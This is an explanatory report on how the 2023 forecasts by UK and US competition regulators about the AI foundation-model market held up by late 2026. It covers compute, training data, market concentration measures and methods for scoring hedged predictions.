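# How Well Early-2020s Official Predictions About the AI Market Held Up

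## The official and analyst claims of 2023

In 2023 two competition regulators, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), set out how they thought the market for foundation models might develop. A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from a broad body of data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Competition regulators mostly study markets in which firms have already established their positions, but firms in this market had not yet done so. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and CMA staff preparing the agency's main report on the subject, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), found no systematic data on usage, users or revenue that would show which models led.

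Both agencies wanted to know whether newcomers could build competitive models or whether a few firms would dominate the business. The most likely firms were incumbents, meaning companies already powerful in a related market such as search, cloud services or office software. Researchers and industry figures were also making forecasts at the time. As of December 2026, the market has existed long enough to check many of these claims against events.

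### From chips to products

Most of the claims concern one link or another in the chain of work that leads to an AI product.

The chain starts with chips. Ordinary processors are too slow for the enormous number of arithmetic operations needed to train a foundation model, so developers use accelerator chips that perform many operations in parallel. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia was the main supplier in 2023. The CMA attributed Nvidia's lead partly to years of making its chips work well with the software that AI researchers use. Google designs its own accelerator and rents it out only through its own cloud. The industry calls the processing power these chips supply "compute". Training the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model took 2,048 Nvidia chips 21 days.

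Few developers own data centres on that scale, so most rent. The largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. In 2023 a developer could pay their on-demand prices, with no guarantee that chips would be available. It could also commit to one or three years at a lower rate, but might then wait six to nine months for the capacity. Or it could form a partnership, in which the cloud provider might use the developer's model in its own services or offer it to its customers. Some developers described a partnership as critical, and the CMA understood that only a few had secured one.

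Model makers (companies or institutes that train foundation models from scratch) also needed data. Most of it came from the public web, often through collections such as C4, about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English text. Some makers added proprietary data, such as academic journals or image libraries, which a private owner controls and may sell. Makers could also use synthetic data, which a model or a simulation generates.

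Once the maker has chips and data, it can begin pre-training, the first stage and usually the one that uses the most data. Software breaks the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns how they relate to one another. Training stores what the model learns by adjusting numbers called parameters. The CMA cited an estimate that the compute for LLaMA cost about $4 million, and a report that OpenAI had spent over $100 million developing GPT-4.

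Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, to make it behave as users expect or to specialise it in a field such as law. It can be very cheap. Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA into the chatbot Vicuna for about $300, but they could do so only because Meta had already paid to pre-train LLaMA and let them have the model.

The chain ends with products: chatbots, features inside search engines and office software, and paid interfaces that other companies use to send requests to a model. Each request uses some compute, so an extra user costs the provider something, which is much less true of most online services.

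Makers can release a model as open-weight, which lets anyone download its trained parameters, or as closed, which makes it available only through the maker's own products or paid interfaces. The regulators usually wrote "open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact because many makers publish the parameters but not the training data. In August 2023 the CMA counted 160 foundation models and classed 68 of them as open. Closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored highest in its comparison. Models at or near the best performance of their time are called frontier models.

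Some firms work at several points along the chain. Google has chips, a cloud, a search index, models, and products that can use those models. Microsoft has a cloud, a search engine and office software, and its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI gave it access to OpenAI's models. That overlap worried the regulators. A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction that burdens newcomers more than established firms, and an expensive input can be a barrier even if no firm misbehaves. Foreclosure, by contrast, occurs when a firm uses its control of an input or a sales channel to shut rivals out.

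### The FTC post and the CMA report

On 29 June 2023 staff of the FTC's Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology published "Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns" on the agency's technology blog. They described three essential inputs (data, skilled people and compute) and argued that whoever controlled one of them might use it to weaken competition. Their examples included bundling AI with existing products, giving favoured partners better access to cloud capacity, and buying up young rivals. They also expected that an early leader might benefit from a feedback loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and draws more users. They saw open-source models as a possible counterweight but warned that firms can start with open models and close them later.

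The FTC staff's blog post had no legal force, and the staff accused no company of breaking the law over generative AI. They framed nearly all of their argument as what "may" or "could" happen. The post mattered mainly because it came from staff in the Bureau of Competition, which investigates antitrust cases for the FTC.

The CMA's report of 18 September 2023 is much longer, at 128 pages. For what the agency called an initial review, staff collected information from over 70 stakeholders: model makers, businesses that use models, consumer and industry bodies, and academics. The review had begun on 4 May with a launch document of the same title, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which said that the review would not, among other things, examine whether developers complied with copyright law or assess the supply of advanced chips in detail. The September report discusses both subjects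 as influences on competition, though the CMA had not studied either in its own right.

The CMA's report did not bind anyone either. The agency wanted it to inform recommendations to government and guidance to companies, and to help decide which issues to examine further. Staff did not define any market in the legal sense, which is normally a first step towards finding that a firm is dominant. Much of the evidence is also hard for outsiders to assess. The chapter on model development repeatedly uses phrases like "we have heard", usually without naming the source, and many of the people the CMA heard from had a financial interest in its conclusions.

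At the centre of that chapter are six open questions about how model development would go. "FM" is the CMA's abbreviation for foundation model.

1. "Will access to proprietary data become necessary to compete?" If public text stopped yielding better models, owners of private collections would gain.
2. "Will models become larger?" Growth would push up the bill for chips and data.
3. "Will FMs be highly generalised?" A few models that did almost everything well would leave less room for specialised ones.
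4. "Is cutting edge performance required to compete?" Customers who are content with less than the frontier can buy from smaller makers.
5. "Will large technology companies and first movers have an advantage?" The CMA had in mind economies of scale, resources shared across products, and feedback from users.
6. "Will open-source models remain a key part of the market?" That depended on who would go on paying for pre-training, and on the licence terms they set.

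The questions depend on one another. For instance, larger models would make it hardest for newcomers to enter the market if customers also insisted on frontier performance and size remained the main way to reach it.

The CMA then described a "positive" and a "concerning" outcome. In the positive one, several independent firms compete to produce leading models, innovative firms can get the inputs they need, and both open and closed models are available. In the concerning one, restricted access to inputs leaves only a handful of firms able to create and maintain the leading models, and these firms are strong enough to offer only closed models, at unfair prices and on unfair terms. The agency did not claim that either would happen.

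### Forecasts from outside the agencies

The CMA based some of its questions on other people's predictions. Its worry about data drew on *Will we run out of data?* (2022) by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, which it cited for the possibility that developers could fully exploit the stock of high-quality language data within three years. On synthetic data, it cited two studies of "model collapse", one by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues (2023). In those experiments, models trained on other models' output developed defects that could become irreversible.

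Wired reported in April 2023 that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, thought the age of giant AI models was already over. In "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a leaked memo published by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, a Google engineer argued that open models were cheaper and easier to customise than closed ones and put competitive pressure on them. David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker were more sceptical about openness. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), they described "open" as often more a marketing term than a technical one, and they shared the FTC staff's concern about firms that use openness to build a market position and then withdraw it.

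### Why the agencies spoke so early

This was partly because the UK government had published a white paper in March 2023 asking regulators, including the CMA, to consider how they would support the development of AI. The agencies also believed they had been too slow to act when search engines, social networks and other online platforms became dominant. In an April 2024 speech, *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase on AI*, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, asked whether authorities could have responded faster to the threat that large digital platforms posed to competition. She said that, with hindsight, the answer was "almost certainly 'yes'".

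She said this almost a year after the review began, so on its own it might be a justification after the fact. But the CMA had already drawn the same lesson in its launch document of May 2023, where it recalled the optimism that came with the internet and the smartphone and warned that a period of "a thousand flowers blooming" can give way to concentrated market power. The FTC staff likewise wrote of protecting competition at "key inflection points". This is anticipatory policy, in which a public body acts on a market problem it expects but has not yet observed.

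The agencies also looked for patterns familiar from search and social media, such as feedback loops, markets that tip to a single winner, and incumbents that extend their power into the next market. The CMA recognised that AI did not fit these patterns perfectly. It noted the cost of serving each request, and it found it unclear whether the models of the time benefited from network effects at all.

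### How the wording changed in 2024

The CMA's tone hardened within seven months. Its update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), published on 11 April, said the sector was developing "in ways that risk negative market outcomes". It named three risks: that firms might restrict access to critical inputs, that incumbents might use their hold on consumer and business markets to distort choice, and that partnerships might reinforce the power of the firms involved. In a press release the same day, the CMA counted over 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Cardell said the agency had started out curious and now had "real concerns". *Will Big Tech dominate AI?*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, also describes a shift from a first report that was largely neutral about outcomes to a definite worry.

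In its update, the CMA worried mostly about the largest technology firms. It was less concerned on other points. It saw "some signs" that the supply of chips was diversifying, and it called open-source models an important force for competition.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, issued an advisory opinion on 28 June 2024. It described high barriers to entry and listed many possible abuses, including chip suppliers restricting supply and large firms hiring away a start-up's whole team. It also identified developments that might lower the barriers, such as public supercomputers, smaller models and synthetic data. The authority said it was too early to conclude definitively whether any firm held market power.

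*Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), published on 23 July 2024, had the strongest collective wording. Its four signatories headed competition enforcement at the European Commission, the CMA, the US Department of Justice and the FTC. They named much the same three risks as the CMA had in April, and committed to using their powers before such risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms". Each agency still made its own decisions, so the statement created no joint policy or new powers.

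By September the language from Brussels was calmer. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024) summarised around 120 responses to a European Commission consultation on generative AI, most of them from companies or business representatives. People in the sector called it "very dynamic". The wait for Nvidia's H100 chip had fallen from nearly twelve months at the end of 2023 to three or four, and respondents were unsure how strong feedback loops would be. The brief still described data, chips and skilled staff as potential bottlenecks, and noted that Commission officials were looking into several partnerships. The tone probably differs partly because Vestager and her co-signatories were announcing their resolve as heads of agencies, while the September brief is a staff paper that does not necessarily give the Commission's official position.

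## How to score hedged predictions

Most of what the two agencies wrote in 2023 is hard to prove wrong. The CMA wrote that proprietary data "may become increasingly important", and that the data and resources of large technology companies "may provide them with an insurmountable advantage". The FTC's *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns* says that firms controlling essential inputs "may be able to leverage their control". These statements would still be true if the events never happened. Few of the agencies' predictions give a date, so a defender can also say that the predicted event has not happened yet.

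The CMA hedged further in footnote 157 of its report, attached to the passage that introduces its open questions. It called the outcomes it described "necessarily stylised" and wrote that "we do not claim that any of these options will materialise". It was only extrapolating, for analysis, from features and trends it thought might emerge. On a strict reading, these outcomes are not predictions and cannot be scored.

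### The dispute over footnote 157

Lawyers criticised this caution over both data and compute. Mondaq's *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report*, a law-firm commentary, objected that the CMA "provides no evidence that any of these uncertainties are likely to happen". It asked why scraping the web would stop providing enough data when the internet was still growing so fast. It also pointed out that the CMA had not suggested that any cloud provider had refused, or was likely to refuse, to supply a developer with compute. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright later made both objections in much the same words, and added that developers were already buying data under non-exclusive licences.

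The CMA should have given readers some view of how likely the entry barriers were, because it opened the chapter by promising to evaluate "the likelihood and nature" of those barriers. In footnote 157, in the same chapter, it effectively answered this criticism in advance by distinguishing scenarios from forecasts. That distinction is sound, since a town can plan for a flood without taking a view on whether one is coming, but it doesn't fulfil the CMA's promise to evaluate likelihood.

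The criticism also goes too far, because the CMA did have evidence about data. It had the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, and some stakeholders had told it that newly added public data was bringing much smaller gains because it was repetitive or of poor quality. This was evidence that a mechanism existed, but the CMA had no estimate of how probable the outcome was.

*The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, by Cowen, Yakhno and Russell of the law firm Preiskel & Co, made the opposite complaint, that the CMA was too indecisive. They thought that network effects and lock-in were pushing the industry towards monopoly, and that the CMA was naive not to commit itself to that view. Because the CMA's report gave no probabilities, one group of lawyers could read it as too alarmed and another as not alarmed enough.

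### Putting a number on "could"

Forecasters who state probabilities usually have their work graded with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% every time always scores 0.25.

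To score the CMA or the FTC staff this way, someone would first have to turn "could" into a number, and people disagree about which number. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* reports an online quiz in which over 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 common phrases, and *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) tabulates the answers. The median for "could happen" was 40%, but a tenth of respondents put it at 15% or lower and another tenth at 60% or higher. "May happen" had the same median and nearly the same spread. Most respondents who gave their background were native English speakers, so poor English does not explain the disagreement.

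"Possible" is no better. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), "possible" has the widest spread of any common probability expression, with some people placing it near 0% and others near 50%.

Such misreadings have had serious consequences. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman recounts that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

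The table shows what the choice does to a Brier score. The numbers are illustrative, since neither agency gave any.

| Reading of "could" | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If a scorer reads "could" as 60%, whether the event happens changes the score by only 0.20. Switching to a 20% reading would change it by 0.32 or 0.48, depending on the outcome, so the choice of reading affects the score more than the outcome does. For a scorer who starts at 20%, the outcome matters more, because it changes the score by 0.60.

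The probability assigned to a hedge word can reverse the judgement on a whole set of claims. If two of ten "could" claims came true, reading "could" as 20% gives an average Brier score of 0.16, much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Reading it as 60% gives 0.32, which is worse. If six of the ten came true, the 20% reading gives 0.40 and the 60% reading gives 0.24. A Brier score for either agency would therefore depend heavily on how the scorer interprets words like "could".

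Vague wording also favours whoever uses it. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, an article on workshops run by the forecasting firm Good Judgment, points out that people who write "may" and "could" can take credit if the event happens and deny having predicted it if it does not. The point is sound, though the firm has an interest in making it because it sells training in numerical forecasting.

### Splitting a claim into parts

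The reasoning behind a hedged claim can be scored. Nearly all the agencies' important claims are conditional predictions of the form "if A happens, B will follow" or, more often, "if A happens, B may follow". An agency that makes such a prediction is claiming that A and B are connected, not that A will happen.

The CMA, for example, wrote that if models kept growing to stay competitive, development might be restricted to firms that already had the necessary computing infrastructure. The table adds the CMA's two other conditions, splits the claim into its conditions, causal link, consequence and date, and lists what to observe for each part.

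| Part | The CMA's claim | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Models keep growing, users need the best performance, and size is the main route to it | Compute used to train frontier models; which models customers buy |
| Causal link | The cost of compute and data keeps newcomers out | Training costs; whether newcomers could raise the money and rent the chips |
| Consequence | Only firms that already have the infrastructure develop leading models | Who makes models at or near the frontier, and when they entered |
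| Date | None given | Position in December 2026 |

The split shows how much the conditions protect the prediction from being proved wrong. If each of the three conditions had an even chance and they were independent (again, invented numbers), all three would be met only one time in eight. The CMA could then be entirely right about the link, but there might never be a chance to test it.

Once each part has a measure, four verdicts cover the possible results:

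- *Held*: the condition came about, and the consequence followed in roughly the way the author described.
- *Partly held*: the consequence followed in only part of the market, or more weakly than the author described, or on some reasonable measures and not others.
- *Failed*: the condition came about and the consequence did not, or the opposite happened.
- *Cannot be scored*: the condition never came about, the date has not arrived, nobody can observe the outcome, or the claim fits every outcome.

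A claim without a condition needs only its consequence checked.

A conditional prediction earns no credit if its condition was never met, even if the predicted consequence happened for another reason. Formal logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, but scoring forecasts that way would reward people for predictions about things that never happened. For example, if frontier models had stopped growing and a few firms had come to dominate anyway, the CMA's argument about model size would still be untested.

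"May" also needs a fixed meaning. The most reasonable reading of "A may lead to B" is that the author thinks A makes B more likely. One case can't refute that outright, because B can become more likely and still not happen. "Failed" therefore means that the reasoning pointed the wrong way in the only market we can observe, not that the agency said something false.

Some passages allow for opposite outcomes. The CMA wrote that if developers had to buy proprietary data, this could stimulate a dynamic market of data providers, but that it could stifle competition if only a few existing developers could access the most useful sources. The second half is usable as a conditional prediction. Together, the two halves allow for almost any result, so a scorer can make the CMA look right or wrong by choosing which half to quote.

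### The forecasts with dates

The CMA's report contains a few forecasts with both a number and a date, but the CMA made none of them itself. In paragraph 2.38, the CMA quoted two consulting firms to show that the market would keep growing.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) predicted that the total addressable market for uses of generative AI would rise from $18 billion in 2023 to $121 billion in 2027. That implies growth of about 61% a year, or roughly $75 billion in 2026 if growth is steady. The forecast can't be scored until 2027 is over, and even then total revenue will not settle it without BCG's own definition of the market. A total addressable market is normally an estimate of what sellers could earn if they reached every suitable customer, and actual sales can fall far short of it. Cowen and colleagues repeated the figure as the "total market", which sounds like a measure of actual sales.

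Gartner made two predictions, and the target dates for both have passed. The first was that by 2024, 40% of enterprise applications would have conversational AI embedded in them, up from less than 5% in 2020. Checking this requires a list of enterprise applications and a rule for what counts as embedded, such as whether a help button that opens a chatbot qualifies. The CMA's quotation includes neither, and it is unclear whether "by 2024" means the start of the year or the end.

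Gartner also predicted that by 2025 generative AI would account for 10% of all data produced, up from less than 1% in 2022. This is even harder to score, because the total includes every security video, sensor reading and backup copy in the world. Both Gartner forecasts look far more precise than anything the CMA wrote on its own account, but as quoted, both still belong in the "cannot be scored" category.

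Besides giving a number and a date, the forecaster has to name a quantity that somebody measures. The CMA asked whether open-source models would "remain a key part of the market". That question has no number or date, but it is easier to investigate than Gartner's 10% because people count the use of such models, if imperfectly.

### Measuring concentration

Many of the 2023 claims come down to whether a few firms would dominate. Economists often summarise this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Take an invented market with five firms whose shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%:

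40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850

A monopoly would score 10,000, and ten equal firms would score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.5. If the firms with 15% and 5% merged, the index would rise by 150 to 3,000. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest firms. The leader here accounts for more than half of the total and the smallest firm for less than 1%, so an error in the leader's share distorts the index far more than omitting a small rival.

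The formula is simple, but it needs market shares, and in AI it is unclear what they should be shares of. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines turnover, token volume, model downloads and web traffic. Firms supply models in so many ways that it is hard to find comparable data that cover the whole market.

Turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic would disagree because they measure different things. Turnover leaves out free use and companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines. Token volume counts cheap and expensive tokens equally. Downloads exclude closed models, and one download may serve millions of requests or none. Web traffic includes visits to chatbot sites but not the requests that other companies' software sends directly to a model.

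Measured market concentration can differ greatly depending on whether shares are based on tokens or revenue. MIT Sloan describes research on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Over five months, closed models handled close to 80% of the tokens but took nearly 96% of the revenue, since they cost about eight times as much per token. If all closed models belonged to one firm and all open ones to another, the HHI would be 6,800 by tokens and about 9,200 by revenue.

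The measured share of open-model use can differ between services. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens passing through a gateway run by Vercel in August 2026. This figure covers only Vercel's customers, although the headline suggests it covers all AI use. OpenRouter's users are not typical either. Nagle, one of the researchers, said the service attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models. Lambert (2026), who maintains a public collection of such data, calls the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*.

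Competition lawyers normally define the market, calculate firms' shares of it, and then judge whether any firm has power over it. Thomas concludes that where nobody can calculate shares for the whole market, these steps merge into a single inquiry into how far firms constrain one another. Thomas calls for more empirical research, especially surveys, to support that inquiry.

*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard instead of a single figure, with separate indices for market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. This suits the 2023 claims better than the HHI does, since several of them concern entry or inputs rather than market shares. But the weights on the indices vary by technology and over time, and whoever sets them can skew the result.

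The CMA also had no systematic market data in 2023, so its report provides no official baseline for calculating how much market concentration has changed. A scorer can still look at the state of the market in 2026 and at which firms have entered or left. If the measures of concentration agree, a verdict of "held" or "failed" is reasonable. If they conflict, the strongest defensible verdict is "partly held", and the scorer should name the measure that supports it.

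### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecaster, a competition agency can prevent some of what it warns about, and the CMA intended to. Its update paper confirmed a set of principles for guiding the market towards good outcomes, and the law firm Linklaters, in its commentary *Oops AI did it again* (2024), read the CMA as wanting to act early. If a company then decided against an exclusive deal for fear of an investigation, the CMA's warning would look mistaken because it had worked.

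The argument that a warning prevented the harm it predicted could excuse any failed prediction, so it needs limits. It should not apply to predictions about things a regulator's report could not change, such as how much useful text there is on the public web or whether larger models perform better. For predictions about conduct, such as refusing to supply rivals or bundling a chatbot with office software, a scorer can look for an identifiable change in behavior. A firm might have altered a contract after an agency opened an inquiry, for instance, or behaved differently in countries where no agency was watching. Without such evidence, the claim that the warning prevented the harm is a guess and should not change a score from "failed" to "held".

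### The interests of the scorers

Nobody with detailed knowledge of this market is entirely neutral about it. In November 2026 the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, published a study that found the generative AI market dynamic and competitive. In its announcement, the CCIA (2026) highlighted falling prices, rivals repeatedly overtaking market leaders, and start-ups' large share of new application revenue. These are all relevant to competition, but none concerns who controls chips and cloud capacity, which was central to the regulators' case in 2023.

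Regulators have the opposite temptation, because an agency that warned of a danger looks better if the danger was real, and better still if its action averted it. Law firms advise companies that regulators may investigate, or rivals that complain about those companies. Companies that sell access to models also publish much of the usage data, and Lambert describes some of the start-ups' figures as marketing.

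Their evidence can still be useful. The CCIA may be right about prices, and anyone can check a price list. The greater danger is that a scorer with a stake in the result will choose the measure and date that produce the preferred verdict. This is possible without misstating any facts, because there are several measures of concentration and most claims have no agreed date. The best protection is to set the measure and date from the wording of the original claim before looking at the results. Evidence also deserves more weight when it goes against its supplier's interest, as it would if the CCIA reported that its members were shutting out rivals.

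## Training data and data ownership

In 2023 the CMA worried that model makers would use up the good public text, and that whoever owned private data would then have an advantage. The argument has four linked claims, and FTC staff made their own version of the one about firms with platforms. The table gives each claim in the CMA's wording, with a measure chosen to fit that wording.

| Claim | The CMA's words | What to observe |
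|---|---|---|
| Public text runs out | High-quality language data "could be fully exploited within three years" | Size of the largest training sets against the stock of text; whether pre-training still improves models |
| Private data becomes necessary | Proprietary data "may become increasingly important" | What makers pay for |
| Owners of platforms and search engines gain | A web index "could become necessary to compete effectively" | Whether firms without one make leading models |
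| Synthetic data does not fill the gap | It "might not provide an immediate alternative data source" | Whether generated data harms models in practice |

The CMA published in September 2023, so the claim about public text came due in September 2026.

### How long the text would last

The three-year figure came from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast by the research group Epoch. The first version predicted that AI developers would probably exhaust "high-quality" text before 2026. The term mostly meant text that somebody had already selected or edited, such as books, news, scientific papers and Wikipedia. A 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. By then other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than hand-picked collections, so far more of the web counted as usable.

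The revised estimate of supply starts from Google's index, which the group put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The group's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each value, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

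They then made two corrections. They judged that makers could use only 10 to 40% of web text without weakening the model. But a model can learn from the same passage more than once, and they treated repetition as worth up to five times as much data. With illustrative values of 20% and a factor of four, the corrections nearly cancel out:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

This matches the paper's own figure for the effective stock.

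For demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models released between 2010 and 2024. Training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. The largest one they cited belonged to Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, at 15 trillion tokens. If S is the stock, D the largest training set and g the yearly growth factor, the time to exhaustion is

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g) = ln(400/15) / ln(2.4) ≈ 3.75 years

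which points to the start of 2028. The paper's full model also allows for limits on compute, but its median falls in the same year.

The exhaustion date depends less on the size of the stock than on how fast demand grows. Doubling the stock would delay exhaustion by only nine or ten months, because demand more than doubles every year. If demand grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year, the low end of the paper's range, the text would last until 2029. At the high end, a factor of about three, it would run out in early 2027. On the central trend, the largest training set in September 2026 would have held about 120 trillion tokens, just under a third of the stock.

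The leading companies don't publish the size of their training sets, so nobody outside them can check that figure. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) mentions hundreds of trillions of tokens in passing. That would be close to the whole stock, although the total could include repeated and generated text.

AI developers also learned to get more out of the same web text. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet,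 and their builders used software trained to recognise text that improves a model.

Their largest runs used about five million times less compute than outside estimates for GPT-4, and Patel and Han think large models may gain less from selective filtering. Some of the improvement also came before the CMA's report. Even so, the result supports one stakeholder's view, given to the CMA, that filtering web data well might matter more than adding proprietary data.

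### Whether pre-training stalled

The CMA cared about the stock of text because it expected performance gains to become harder once developers had used it up. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released figures that help to test this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

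Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the true next word, "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test set, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. A lower loss is better. Reversing the logarithm turns a loss back into a typical probability, so a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%.

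GPT-3.5 had that score, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's figures. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a later model, which scored about 0.76, or 47%.

Most of the improvement in pretraining loss after GPT-4 came late. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

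In early 2025, OpenAI could evidently reach a lower loss with the data it already had by building a bigger model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from that time, scored about as well on perplexity as the much later GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2, however, was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so anyone judging the CMA's prediction at the end of 2025 might have concluded that public text had run out.

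The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the sudden drop. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the company can't keep improving as fast as the sevenfold acceleration suggests, but engineering trouble, rather than a shortage of text, would still have caused the flat stretch.

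The record is an imperfect test of the CMA's claim. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, whereas the CMA was worried about ordinary language. A developer can lower a model's loss on code by adding more code to the training data, whatever the supply of good prose. The test set is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the loss.

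A second company's figures make it less likely that an artefact is the whole explanation. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and that curve also falls.

The claim that public text would be fully exploited by September 2026 *failed*. The forecasters behind it moved their median date to 2028, and pre-training was improving quickly when the deadline arrived. This verdict is tentative because it relies on an estimate of the size of the largest training sets. It would have to change if a leading AI developer disclosed that it had already used the whole effective stock of public text.

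### Data made to order

OpenAI's models improved a great deal even while their pre-training loss stayed flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering. The two had about the same pre-training loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

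In this kind of training, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a checker scores the result. Training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. The developer needs tasks, an environment for the model to work in, and a reliable way of judging success, and another trillion tokens of web text would not help with any of these. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

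The CMA acknowledged that large volumes of data might matter less if new training methods appeared and spread to a range of competitors. But its reasoning about data ownership was based on pre-training, where volume matters most, and much of the progress came from a later stage of training.

Makers still had to buy data for that later stage, much of it written to order. They pay specialists to write out solutions, grade answers and design tasks. The newsletter SemiAnalysis has estimated that the labs spend single-digit billions of dollars on human-made data. In 2023 some stakeholders told the CMA that data for shaping a model's behaviour was costly and difficult to obtain, while others said it might cost tens of millions of dollars, which a start-up with venture capital could perhaps afford. The SemiAnalysis figure covers several labs and the 2023 figure a single developer, so they aren't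 directly comparable, but makers clearly came to spend much more.

The CMA's unconditional statement that proprietary data may become increasingly important *partly held*. AI developers spent heavily on data that competitors could not simply download. However, much of it was new work by paid experts, whereas the CMA had mainly discussed archives that somebody already owned. A newcomer can hire experts such as mathematicians without the rival's consent it would need to use that rival's database.

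The CMA's stronger claim was that private data would become necessary if public text ran out. This claim cannot be scored because there is no good evidence that public text did run out. The spending on experts had a different cause, so it does not count as support for the claim.

Makers also produced data with their own models. The CMA doubted this approach because of model collapse. In a toy example, the "model" is a bell curve fitted to 100 numbers. Each round replaces those numbers with 100 new ones drawn from the curve, then fits a new curve to them. The variance shrinks by an average of 1% per round, so after 100 rounds only about 37% remains (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Rare values disappear early, and later rounds can't recover them.

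The damage comes from discarding the original numbers. Including them in every round keeps the curve from drifting. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human text with generated text, or using more varied data, reduced the harm. Developers can also reject bad output before training on it. This is easiest in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check an answer. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data.

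In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. At the paper's rate of 0.8 words per token, that is a potential supply about three times the size of Llama 3's training set. Most of this text would be useless for training, and nobody has shown that filtering works as well for essays as it does for proofs.

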